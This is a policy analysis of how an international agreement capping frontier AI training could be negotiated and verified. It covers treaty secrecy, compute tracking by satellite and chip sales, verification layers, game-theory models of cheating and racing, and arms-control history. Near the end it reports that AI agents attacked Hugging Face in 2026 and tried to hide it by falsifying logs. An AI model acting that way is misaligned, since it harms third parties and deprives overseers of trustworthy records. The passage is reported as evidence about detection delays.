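Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat as soon as possible, and the Secretariat publishes them. A state cannot rely on an unregistered agreement before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. But such an agreement is still valid, as the court confirmed in 1994 in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. In the same case, the court treated the signed minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to sign one.

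The rule applies only to binding agreements and doesn't cover how states negotiate them. Governments can keep their talks, their offers and the order in which they approach other states secret without breaking it. They can also avoid registering the final terms by making a political declaration instead of a binding agreement.

In the United States, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send executive agreements to Congress. Congress passed it after senators discovered secret commitments to several Asian governments. If the president thought publishing an agreement would harm national security, he could send it to just two committees, which had to keep it secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. State Department regulations exempted non-binding commitments from the reporting requirement.

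Congress closed part of that gap in December 2022. Under rules in force since September 2023, the State Department reports every month. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* explains that the department must now include a non-binding instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of a congressional foreign affairs committee has requested it in writing. A statement in the Congressional Record (2022) calls the original act important but "highly-limited", and says that even the wider version is only a starting point and doesn't replace consulting Congress during negotiations.

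A written plan for the AI incident channel would probably meet the first condition. If it didn't, a committee chair could ask for it, and from January 2027 the chairs will be Democrats. But the law does not cover non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so a text on military AI could fall outside it. The understanding on human control that Bessent described in November poses a more basic problem, because neither government has published a written version for Congress to read.

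### What could stay secret in talks on AI

In talks on frontier AI, negotiators have the most reason to keep their offers secret. If an American negotiator publicly suggested easing chip export rules in exchange for tests of Chinese models, senators would attack the concession before they knew what China would give in return. In private, she could make the offer and withdraw it if China refused. She would still have to involve the governments whose consent she would later need. The Dutch government, for example, would have good reason to object if it learned from a finished text that it was expected to change its export rules on lithography machines.

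Companies also need to hear about some proposals early, because officials may not know whether a rule would work. But officials don't need to tell them everything. For example, an official can ask developers how long it would take to report a large training run without saying which government proposed the reporting requirement or what it offered in return. Still, each additional person who knows about the talks makes a leak more likely.

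If the sponsors used a minimum participation clause, it would be hard to hide the order in which they approached states, since governments usually announce their ratifications. Before signature, the sponsors could negotiate separately with several states that host data centres and avoid telling any of them that it was the last one needed. This would work only as long as those states didn't tell each other about their negotiations.

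Most of the final terms have to be public because people outside government must carry them out. A developer can't obey a compute threshold it doesn't know about, and the owner of a small chip cluster can't register it without knowing that registration is required. American law generally prevents an agency from penalising someone under a rule that it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of the rule. Even if a government could notify five large developers privately, their employees wouldn't know what counted as a violation and so couldn't report one, and a new company might start a forbidden run without knowing it was forbidden.

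A concession on chips would be much harder to keep secret than Kennedy's promise on missiles. Export officials would have to tell suppliers they could sell, and rivals would notice the deliveries.

Some details of verification should stay confidential. If testers published their questions, developers could train models to pass the tests, and if inspectors announced every visit, a violator could prepare. Publishing test results that describe how to attack a computer network could also do harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency already publishes its main inspection agreements with governments but keeps many of the technical arrangements private.

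Confidentiality caused trouble for the Iran nuclear agreement in 2015. Two members of Congress learned that the International Atomic Energy Agency had made separate arrangements with Iran about the country's past nuclear work and would not show them the texts. Opponents called these "secret side deals", although the agency normally keeps such arrangements confidential. The sponsors of an AI agreement could expect the same accusation unless they told legislators beforehand which details would stay confidential and who could read them.

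## What can outsiders see of compute use?

Outsiders can often see a large data centre a year or more before it opens, but they can rarely tell what its chips are doing, which they would need to know to verify a limit on training. A government can check on a rival using data on chip sales and power supply, satellite images, company statements and inspections, but these all reveal more about how many chips there are than about how they are used.

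Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has made the most detailed public attempt to combine such evidence in an open database of large AI data centres. *Data Centers* counts 96 sites, mostly in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. *Methodology* estimates that the database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database could therefore be missing between a fifth and more than two-thirds of the total.

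### Chip sales

Sales records are most useful for showing who owns chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Outsiders can know who owns chips without knowing where they are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips. The later figure of 46% is a share of computing capacity, so a powerful chip counts for more than a weak one.

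Sales figures don't give much warning either. Epoch assumes that chips start running about three months after a company buys them, and many sellers publish their totals only once a quarter.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips not yet made. They think that because so few firms can make advanced chips and their memory, governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. Inspectors would then need to search for unknown chips only once, when the agreement began. Their judgement covers only the technology, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

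### Satellite images of construction and cooling

Epoch recognises an AI data centre from above by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit in sharper commercial images.

Observers get most of their warning during construction. The large sites Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Finke cites 12 months as the shortest planned time for a one-gigawatt site, although the fastest build so far took only about four months.

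Cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a building can use, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Epoch expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of its size.

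To convert a power estimate into a number of chips, Epoch AI must also work out which chips the building contains, usually from what the owner has been buying. Epoch's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100s. If the power estimate were off by up to a factor of 1.4 and everything else were right, the true number could be anywhere from 142,000 to 279,000.

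Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Satellite images are also better for following a known site than for discovering one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In May 2024, the site of a planned data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed little more than two fenced construction yards, and nobody had yet announced what would be built there.

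### Power supply and company statements

Permits can reveal a data centre's power supply before the equipment arrives. Many local governments publish the number and size of the backup generators a company wants to install. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at some of the largest sites it falls well short, so Epoch checks the permit figures against other evidence. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

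Outsiders can easily check a limit on outdoor equipment with aerial photographs, and they caught xAI breaking one at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines to power the site, but an aerial photograph showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

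Company statements often come earliest, but they can be badly wrong. In October 2024 Khazna, the company building the Ajman data centre, said it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then later said the first phase would be finished in December 2026.

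Statements are most useful for facts that a camera can't record, such as the type of chip or the name of a tenant. But companies often keep their rental deals secret. Epoch knows that Google owns the chips in Omaha, but it labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

### Inspection

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare the total with sales records. The result is available the same day, but inspectors can only check sites they know about and are allowed to enter. No international body currently has the right to inspect AI data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants against their designs during construction, and an AI inspectorate could do the same for data centres.

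Inspectors can examine a sample of devices instead of every one. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every thousand of the security processors that would guard AI chips. If 1,000 processors were faulty, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Testing three in every thousand would raise it to 95%. These figures hold only if the test always recognises a faulty processor, which nobody has shown.

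### Is the building training a model?

A data centre has the same chips, cooling and substation whether it is training a model, running a finished one for customers or sitting idle. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a site is complete, ordinary satellite images may show little activity beyond cars in the car park.

Outsiders might be able to tell busy data centres from idle ones by their heat. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a thermal imaging satellite that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on working data centres in future research. Even a perfect heat map would show only that the chips were working hard.

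Power measurements taken inside the building could sometimes distinguish training a model from running one. The difference is not always clear, because during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Knowing that chips are training a model also doesn't show whether the run is legal. Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a permitted run that stops at 9 × 10^23 looks exactly like a forbidden run that has reached the same point.

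### How quickly a forbidden run could finish

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a developer uses 40% of that, 10,000 chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, they reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, while sixteen chips would take about five years.

| H100 chips, at 40% use | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
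|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

Runs can also go faster if they use less precise 8-bit numbers. An H100's peak is then nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch, and 10,000 chips running at half that peak would take 1.2 days.

The sites that are easiest to see could also break a low cap on training compute fastest. Observers could watch a building go up for a year, estimate its capacity fairly well, and still learn of a forbidden run only after it had ended. Even if photographs could show training, weekly ones would usually miss a three-day run. The delay in detecting it would then depend on how soon someone inside talked or an inspector checked the records, and a government deciding whether to comply would take that into account.

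Even seemingly small errors in a database can matter when a compute cap is low. If Epoch had overestimated the Omaha site by a factor of 1.4, it would have counted 57,000 H100s that weren't there. If observers had instead overlooked that many chips, those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about half a day.

A higher cap gives observers more time to detect a violation. At 10^26 operations, California's threshold, a site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the cap. In that time an employee might report the training run, or inspectors might visit several times. But a higher cap also permits more powerful models. A government that chooses a low cap because it fears those models must either accept that violations can happen faster or put monitors inside the data centres.

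### Why states keep inspectors out

Monitors inside a data centre could find out what the chips do, but they might also learn a great deal more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a dangerous military advantage, and sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions.

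In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not succeeded. The effort costs *k*, and success is worth *G*. Together, the two states save *S* if they avoid an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal without inspections is possible only if

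[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The right side is what the arming state expects to gain by cheating. The left side is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance of losing it after cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. Cheating is worth 4. If outside observation catches 20% of unsuccessful efforts, the left side is 2.8, which is less than 4, so there is no deal. If inspectors catch 60%, the left side rises to 6.4. The monitoring state can then deter cheating by giving up 6.25 of the 10 that the deal saves, because 0.64 × 6.25 = 4, and it keeps the other 3.75.

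But inspectors might also learn things that would help the monitoring state in a conflict. If that knowledge were worth 5, the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and attack, or start an arms race from a stronger position, than to keep its 3.75. The other state would foresee this and refuse to admit the inspectors. If the knowledge were worth only 2, the deal would hold.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three historical periods. They argue that Iraq, though it had nothing to hide, obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament.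 The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Like those warships, data centres are large and take a long time to build. A limit on the total power or number of chips in a country's data centres would be easier to check from outside than a limit on training runs, but it would also restrict the chips that serve customers.

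Activity inside a data centre is more like the secrets that Britain wanted to protect. An inspector might see model weights, training methods or military work. Commercial secrets matter more here than they did with warships, because a rival could copy the weights.

The theory is less helpful about false alarms. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors can miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen. Outside estimates of computing power can be too high or too low, so governments would also need a way to settle false alarms.

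### Checks that reveal only compliance

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is to let the monitor learn only whether a state obeyed the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, security features inside a chip keep the developer's data encrypted while a program that both sides have approved tests it. The program reports only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

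The second method uses a small group of separate computers that both sides guard. The monitoring state supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the result. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the room, so it can keep its model inside.

Such a test covers only part of verification, which Baker and colleagues divide into four tasks: confirming that a declared run happened as described, checking that it obeyed the rules, making sure that known data centres ran nothing else, and making sure that there are no unknown ones. A system is roughly as strong as its weakest task. If three tasks each had a 90% chance of exposing a violation and the fourth had a 20% chance, a government that knew this would face little more than a 20% chance of being caught.

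They propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so the failure of one would not ruin the others.

| Layer | What exists | What is still a design or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Commercial versions, and a British pilot of confidential safety tests | Complete records that a hostile government couldn't falsify |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Early technical proposals | Suitable devices, and a way to match the data to a declared run |
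| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Basic measuring equipment | Reliable estimates of how much computing the signals represent |
| Whistleblower programmes | Long use in other fields | Their success against a government that screens its staff |
| Interviews with staff | Long use in other fields | Whether interviewers could spot coordinated lies |
| National intelligence | Working agencies | How much they could find, and whether other states would believe them |

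The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Frontier models have needed large teams. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that the protection large teams provide may weaken as AI takes over more of the research.

The technical layers need much more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, concludes that governments could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds a gap between the checks a treaty would need and those that are ready.

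*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world, without needing a processor that both governments trust. The record would provide raw evidence for later tests of whether a declaration was true, but it would not reveal undeclared data centres.

### Where confidential checks fall short

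Governments would have to trust the equipment that does the checking. Chip companies designed today's security features for ordinary customers, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so they see advantages in separate devices that engineers could add to existing chips.

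Rival governments may also suspect each other's devices of spying. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each AI chip with two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their results differ. Neither government would then have to trust the other's processor, though both would still have to trust the case that protects them. Nobody has yet shown that this design would survive a serious attack by a state.

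Confidential tests are of little use in the search for unknown data centres. Although encryption can hide a model's weights from inspectors, they still see any building they have to enter. If the suspected site is a military base, its owner again faces Coe and Vaynman's dilemma in full. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. They also find that eight earlier proposals focus more on facilities already under supervision than on this search.

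The scale of the methods is also a problem for a low cap. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At 40% of peak performance, 5,000 H100s working for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP. That matches the EU's threshold but is ten times the limit Scher and colleagues want to enforce.

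## Does sequencing still work when compute is visible and information leaks?

Sequencing still works when outsiders can see data centres and insiders leak information, as long as the order doesn't depend on hiding who has already signed. States can join with less risk if they can see whether others are obeying the agreement, but they may ask for more or refuse if they can see what a negotiator has offered and to whom.

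Tracking compute can also reveal the deals used to win signatures. If a sponsor gives a state AI chips in return for signing, for instance, the delivery appears in the same sales records that inspectors would use to check compliance.

### How late can the other parties find out?

Suppose a state gets *v* each month while an agreement works. If it cheats, it gets an extra *g* each month until the other parties find out, *T* months later. The agreement then collapses, and the state gets only *p* a month. It values each month's payoff at *d* times the previous month's, where *d* is less than 1.

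Complying forever is worth *v*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth

[(*v* + *g*)(1 − *d*^*T*) + *p* × *d*^*T*]/(1 − *d*)

The term with *v* + *g* covers the months before discovery, and the term with *p* covers the months after it. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*d*^*T* ≥ *g*/(*v* + *g* − *p*)

The table shows the longest lag, in whole months, at which the state would still comply. It uses invented numbers, with *d* at 0.9 and *v* at 10.

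| Monthly gain from cheating | Collapse leaves the state with nothing (*p* = 0) | Collapse leaves it with half (*p* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 3 months | 2 months |

If leaders were more patient, with *d* at 0.95, the lags in the middle column would roughly double, to 21 and 7 months. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the agreement will fail anyway, has a lower *d* and needs closer watching.

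The lag in this formula ends when the other parties act, which may be well after one of them notices something suspicious. An intelligence agency may need weeks to confirm a suspicion, and governments may need months to agree on a response. Satellite images and power data show where the chips are but seldom what they are being used for, so most of the lag may come from working out what happened inside a building.

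### When one violation is enough

The formula assumes that a cheater gains a little each month and loses the advantage once the others find out. It does not hold if a single violation brings a decisive and lasting lead. In the example, complying forever is worth 100. Suppose a secret training run takes two months and produces a lead worth 150 when it finishes. Cheating is then worth 10 + 9 + 0.81 × 150 = 140.5, even if the other parties discover the run the day after it finishes. If they find and stop it after one month, cheating is worth only 10.

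If a training run would give its developer a decisive advantage, the other parties have to stop it before it ends, because no later punishment can take the lead away. A site with 200,000 H100 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in two weeks, so inspectors who visited once a month could miss the whole run.

A lasting lead doesn't always make cheating worthwhile, because cheating sets off a race that may end in disaster for the cheater too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can either race or keep pace with safety research, which advances more slowly than a racing firm. Once the leading model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm's newest model stays hidden from the other for a fixed time, so a cheater can build a lead it never loses, but its rival starts racing after discovering the cheating.

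If the risk of disaster from racing is low, no equilibrium sustains restraint, however quickly news travels. If the risk is high, restraint can survive any lag in the news. At intermediate risks, it can survive only up to a maximum lag. With one set of the paper's values and a constant risk, the formula gives a maximum lag of 0.09 units of time when the risk is 0.6 per unit, 0.27 when it is 0.75, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. Below 0.5 no lag is short enough, and from 1.0 upwards any lag works. Evidence that frontier training is dangerous could therefore partly substitute for inspections.

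Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Their players are firms that care only about profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that also cared about a disaster's victims should be easier to restrain.

### Can news travel too fast?

Monitoring can also reveal that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine two firms that can each stop for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind before its rival responded.

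When news that a firm has stopped travels faster, stopping first is safer, but so is waiting for the other firm to stop. This matters when each firm fears that its rival will never stop. In the paper's numerical example, one unit of time is the average time a continuing race would take to end in disaster, and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units on average, a plan to stop at the same moment can hold. If it takes less, each firm would rather keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.56 units.

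So at that level of trust, moderately good monitoring is worse than either poor or excellent monitoring. The example assumes a very dangerous race, which is why so little trust can be enough, and nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Still, the result is a reason for governments to have inspectors at work long before a joint pause begins. If each government could confirm within hours that the other had stopped, neither would risk much by going first.

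### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race worse?

Even without an agreement, information about rivals can change how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that this information can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

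Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
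| Milder rivals, capability matters a lot (*e* = 0.5, μ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Milder rivals, capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind, while a team whose capabilities are private takes risks if it knows they are low. In the last row, the danger from private capabilities is greater, so making them public helps. Risk is lowest in all three rows when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but no agreement could rely on this, because developers test their own models. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that teams that keep their capabilities secret may find it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

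Their result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add a measure of decisiveness, which allows luck to affect who wins. At zero, every team has the same chance whatever it does, and as decisiveness rises, the stronger team becomes more likely to win. When decisiveness is low, no team cuts corners, because doing so hardly improves its odds. At moderate levels, private knowledge is the most dangerous case, and public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. In Roussel and colleagues' model of racing and pausing, a pause is likewise easier to sustain when states are less certain how the race will end.

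In the published version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race and more when they learn they are close. They conclude that openness seems to help in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

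Some evidence suggests that large gaps between competitors don't always reduce risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind in a simulated race made participants more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. The participants weren't governments, but laggards in a real race might also take more risks.

Leaders don't always relax when they learn that a rival is behind, either. Fear of a German bomb helped start the American atomic bomb project. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was far behind, but the project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left on moral grounds.

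For AI, the danger may grow as the technology matures. While researchers disagree about how to build much more capable systems, a small lead is a weak predictor of who will win. If one method clearly worked and the remaining step mainly required compute, a lead would be more likely to decide the race, and each side could see from the other's data centres exactly how close it was. Governments that wanted to share information about their developers' progress would do better to agree on limits before that point.

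### Four orders under disclosure

The table compares four ways to build an agreement by what each has to hide.

| Order | What has to stay hidden | Likely effect of disclosure | What later parties may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bilateral deals | Who has signed and who is last | The last state raises its price | Hold out for better terms |
| United States and China first | Offers, while talks continue | Legislators and allies attack concessions early | Follow, or rent out compute until they join |
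| Open coalition first | Very little | Everyone can see that the leaders are missing | Smaller states follow, and the leaders wait |
| Exclusive bloc first | Planned restrictions on outsiders | Outsiders stock up before the restrictions start | Stockpile or join a rival group |

Leaks hurt hidden deals most, since a leak halfway through can turn the gain that Noe and Wang found in a secret order into a loss. In the earlier example, the sponsor needed two governments, whose joint consent was worth 100 to her, and each asked for 67 when it could name the price. Suppose she has paid the first government 67 when the second learns that it is last. If the second government names the price, it now asks for 100 and she loses 67. If she names the price instead, she gains 33, so on average she loses 17.

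The chance of a leak also grows with the number of governments involved. Suppose each government that knows about the deals has a 5% chance of revealing them in any month. The chance that the deals stay secret for six months is then 54% with two governments and 16% with six. An agreement on data centres needs several host countries, and they have good reason to compare offers.

Starting with the United States and China is much less vulnerable to leaks, because the sponsors want the result to be public. They need privacy only for what they offer each other while negotiating. Visible compute could help or hurt them with later parties. A host country could see that the limits were real if both governments signed a cap and inspectors were then allowed into the largest sites. It might doubt them if they signed and kept building enormous data centres, although those could also serve customers.

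An open coalition has the least to hide, and it benefits when others see its members join. Outsiders can also judge it most easily by its actions, such as whether its members inspect their own data centres. But the United States and China can read the coalition's terms and wait for better ones, so hold-outs remain a problem.

An exclusive bloc has to impose restrictions without warning, because a warning would give outsiders time to prepare. The bloc also gives outsiders a reason to hide their compute, as the November chip rule does, so this order is the least compatible with an agreement that depends on declarations.

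Knowing who has signed affects states in different ways. A government that fears being left out, or is waiting for a trusted neighbour to sign, is likely to sign too. A government whose signature is essential to the agreement is likely to hold out, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol. A government that expects to join eventually, on terms that don't depend on what it does before then, has a reason to build and train as much as it can first.

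### Have states raced before limits applied?

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a ban were due to begin. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, and the Soviet Union also tested intensively that October. Similarly, France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996 before supporting the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. China conducted its last test in July 1996, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature.

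A rush can also change the limits. Japan commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* in October 1921, less than three weeks before the Washington naval conference opened. The American and British delegations regarded the ship as unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it, but Japan refused. The compromise allowed the United States to complete two more battleships and Britain to build two new ones.

Something similar happened with chipmaking equipment in 2023, when the Dutch government was about to restrict more of ASML's sales to China. China's share of the company's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third. ASML said it was mostly delivering older orders, so the figures don't prove that all the buyers were stockpiling. But the restrictions were public months before they took full effect, so buyers had good reason to want their machines early.

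Private owners behave the same way. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied forest owners in North Carolina who could lose the right to cut timber if an endangered woodpecker settled on their land. Those with more woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger.

A deadline doesn't always make developers rush. General-purpose models already on the European market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act, two years longer than newer ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify. The company evidently didn't think the extra time was worth rushing for. But the European duties were fairly light, and a cap that banned the next model would give developers a much stronger reason to hurry.

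The gap between signing a training cap and its taking effect is therefore dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 20 months after it was first signed. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish two runs of 10^26 FLOP or more than 200 runs of 10^24. A minimum participation clause makes signing safer for states but may also lengthen this gap.

One way negotiators can reduce the rush is to base limits on a date that has already passed. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, based its limits on each country's 1986 use of the chemicals, so a country gained no larger allowance by using more after the text was public. But in 2007 the members based developing countries' future limits for some of the substitutes on their average use in 2009 and 2010, which gave those countries a reason to use more until then. An agreement that allotted compute by country should use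 a past date, as the original protocol did.

A cap could also apply provisionally from the day of signature, at least to the biggest sites. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies, unless it has made clear it won't join. A last-minute training run might break that rule, but the run could finish before the legal dispute was settled. States that haven't signed have no such duty, so only chip suppliers could slow them down.

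New data centres usually take more than a year to build, so a country can't quickly add a large one in response to a draft agreement. But it can buy chips, rent capacity abroad or start a larger run in the buildings it already has. Observers should therefore watch chip orders and rental contracts most closely in the months before a limit applies.

### What two incidents showed about delay

Two AI incidents in 2026 suggest how quickly news gets out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

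The victim spoke first, the developer identified the probable culprit four days later, and the public waited another five weeks for a full explanation. VOA adds that the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. An inspector who relied on a developer's records would have to consider that the AI might have altered them without the company's knowledge.

Australia's government likewise announced the breach of its own health data portal. VOA's account doesn't date the breach or its discovery, so it doesn't show how long the government took to announce it.

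Both incidents had a victim with computers to examine and a reason to complain. A forbidden training run may have no such victim, because it can take place entirely inside the developer's own buildings and leave no trace on anyone else's network. The other parties might therefore take longer than six weeks to understand one. The incidents are more useful for judging how the US-China channel might work. If Washington had to wait for a complete investigation, it would have told Beijing about the Hugging Face attack in late August, but if it had to send a first warning as soon as a developer suspected its own agents, it could have done so on 20 July.

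### Would somebody inside speak up?

Employees may be the quickest source of information about a hidden run, because they can know about it from the first day. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that somebody reports it in a given month is 63%, and the average wait is about 1.6 months. With 20 people, perhaps because AI does most of the research, the chance falls to 9.5% and the average wait rises to about 10.5 months. In the detection-lag example, a wait of 1.6 months would deter both kinds of cheater, but a wait of 10.5 months would deter neither.

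Real employees don't decide independently. They may all believe that their project is legal, or all be afraid. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons that took effect in 1975, while secretly running a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax outbreak in 1979 made the United States suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had no senior insider's account until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

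An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers would probably expose American violations sooner than Chinese ones. An American engineer can go to a regulator, a journalist or a member of Congress, with some legal protection under SB 53, while a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk prison or worse. Senators would notice this imbalance, so Washington would want other checks on China, such as inspections. Beijing might prefer a system that relied on American openness.

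Whistleblower protection should also distinguish reports of violations from leaks about negotiations, because an employee who reports an undeclared training run helps the agreement work, while an official who publishes a half-finished offer may wreck it. The parties could protect reports made to a named inspectorate and keep ordinary secrecy rules for the talks, though officials would be tempted to classify embarrassing violations as diplomatic secrets.

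### Sharing what intelligence agencies know

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) argues that states often withhold evidence of violations because releasing it would reveal how they got it. A satellite photograph shows a rival how sharp the camera is, and a quoted phone conversation shows which line is tapped. The book finds that states share more when an international organisation can receive such evidence and keep it confidential.

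The International Atomic Energy Agency began to accept more intelligence from its members after missing much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In February 1993 its director, Hans Blix, showed the agency's board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The images helped persuade the board to demand a special inspection. Despite the evidence, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

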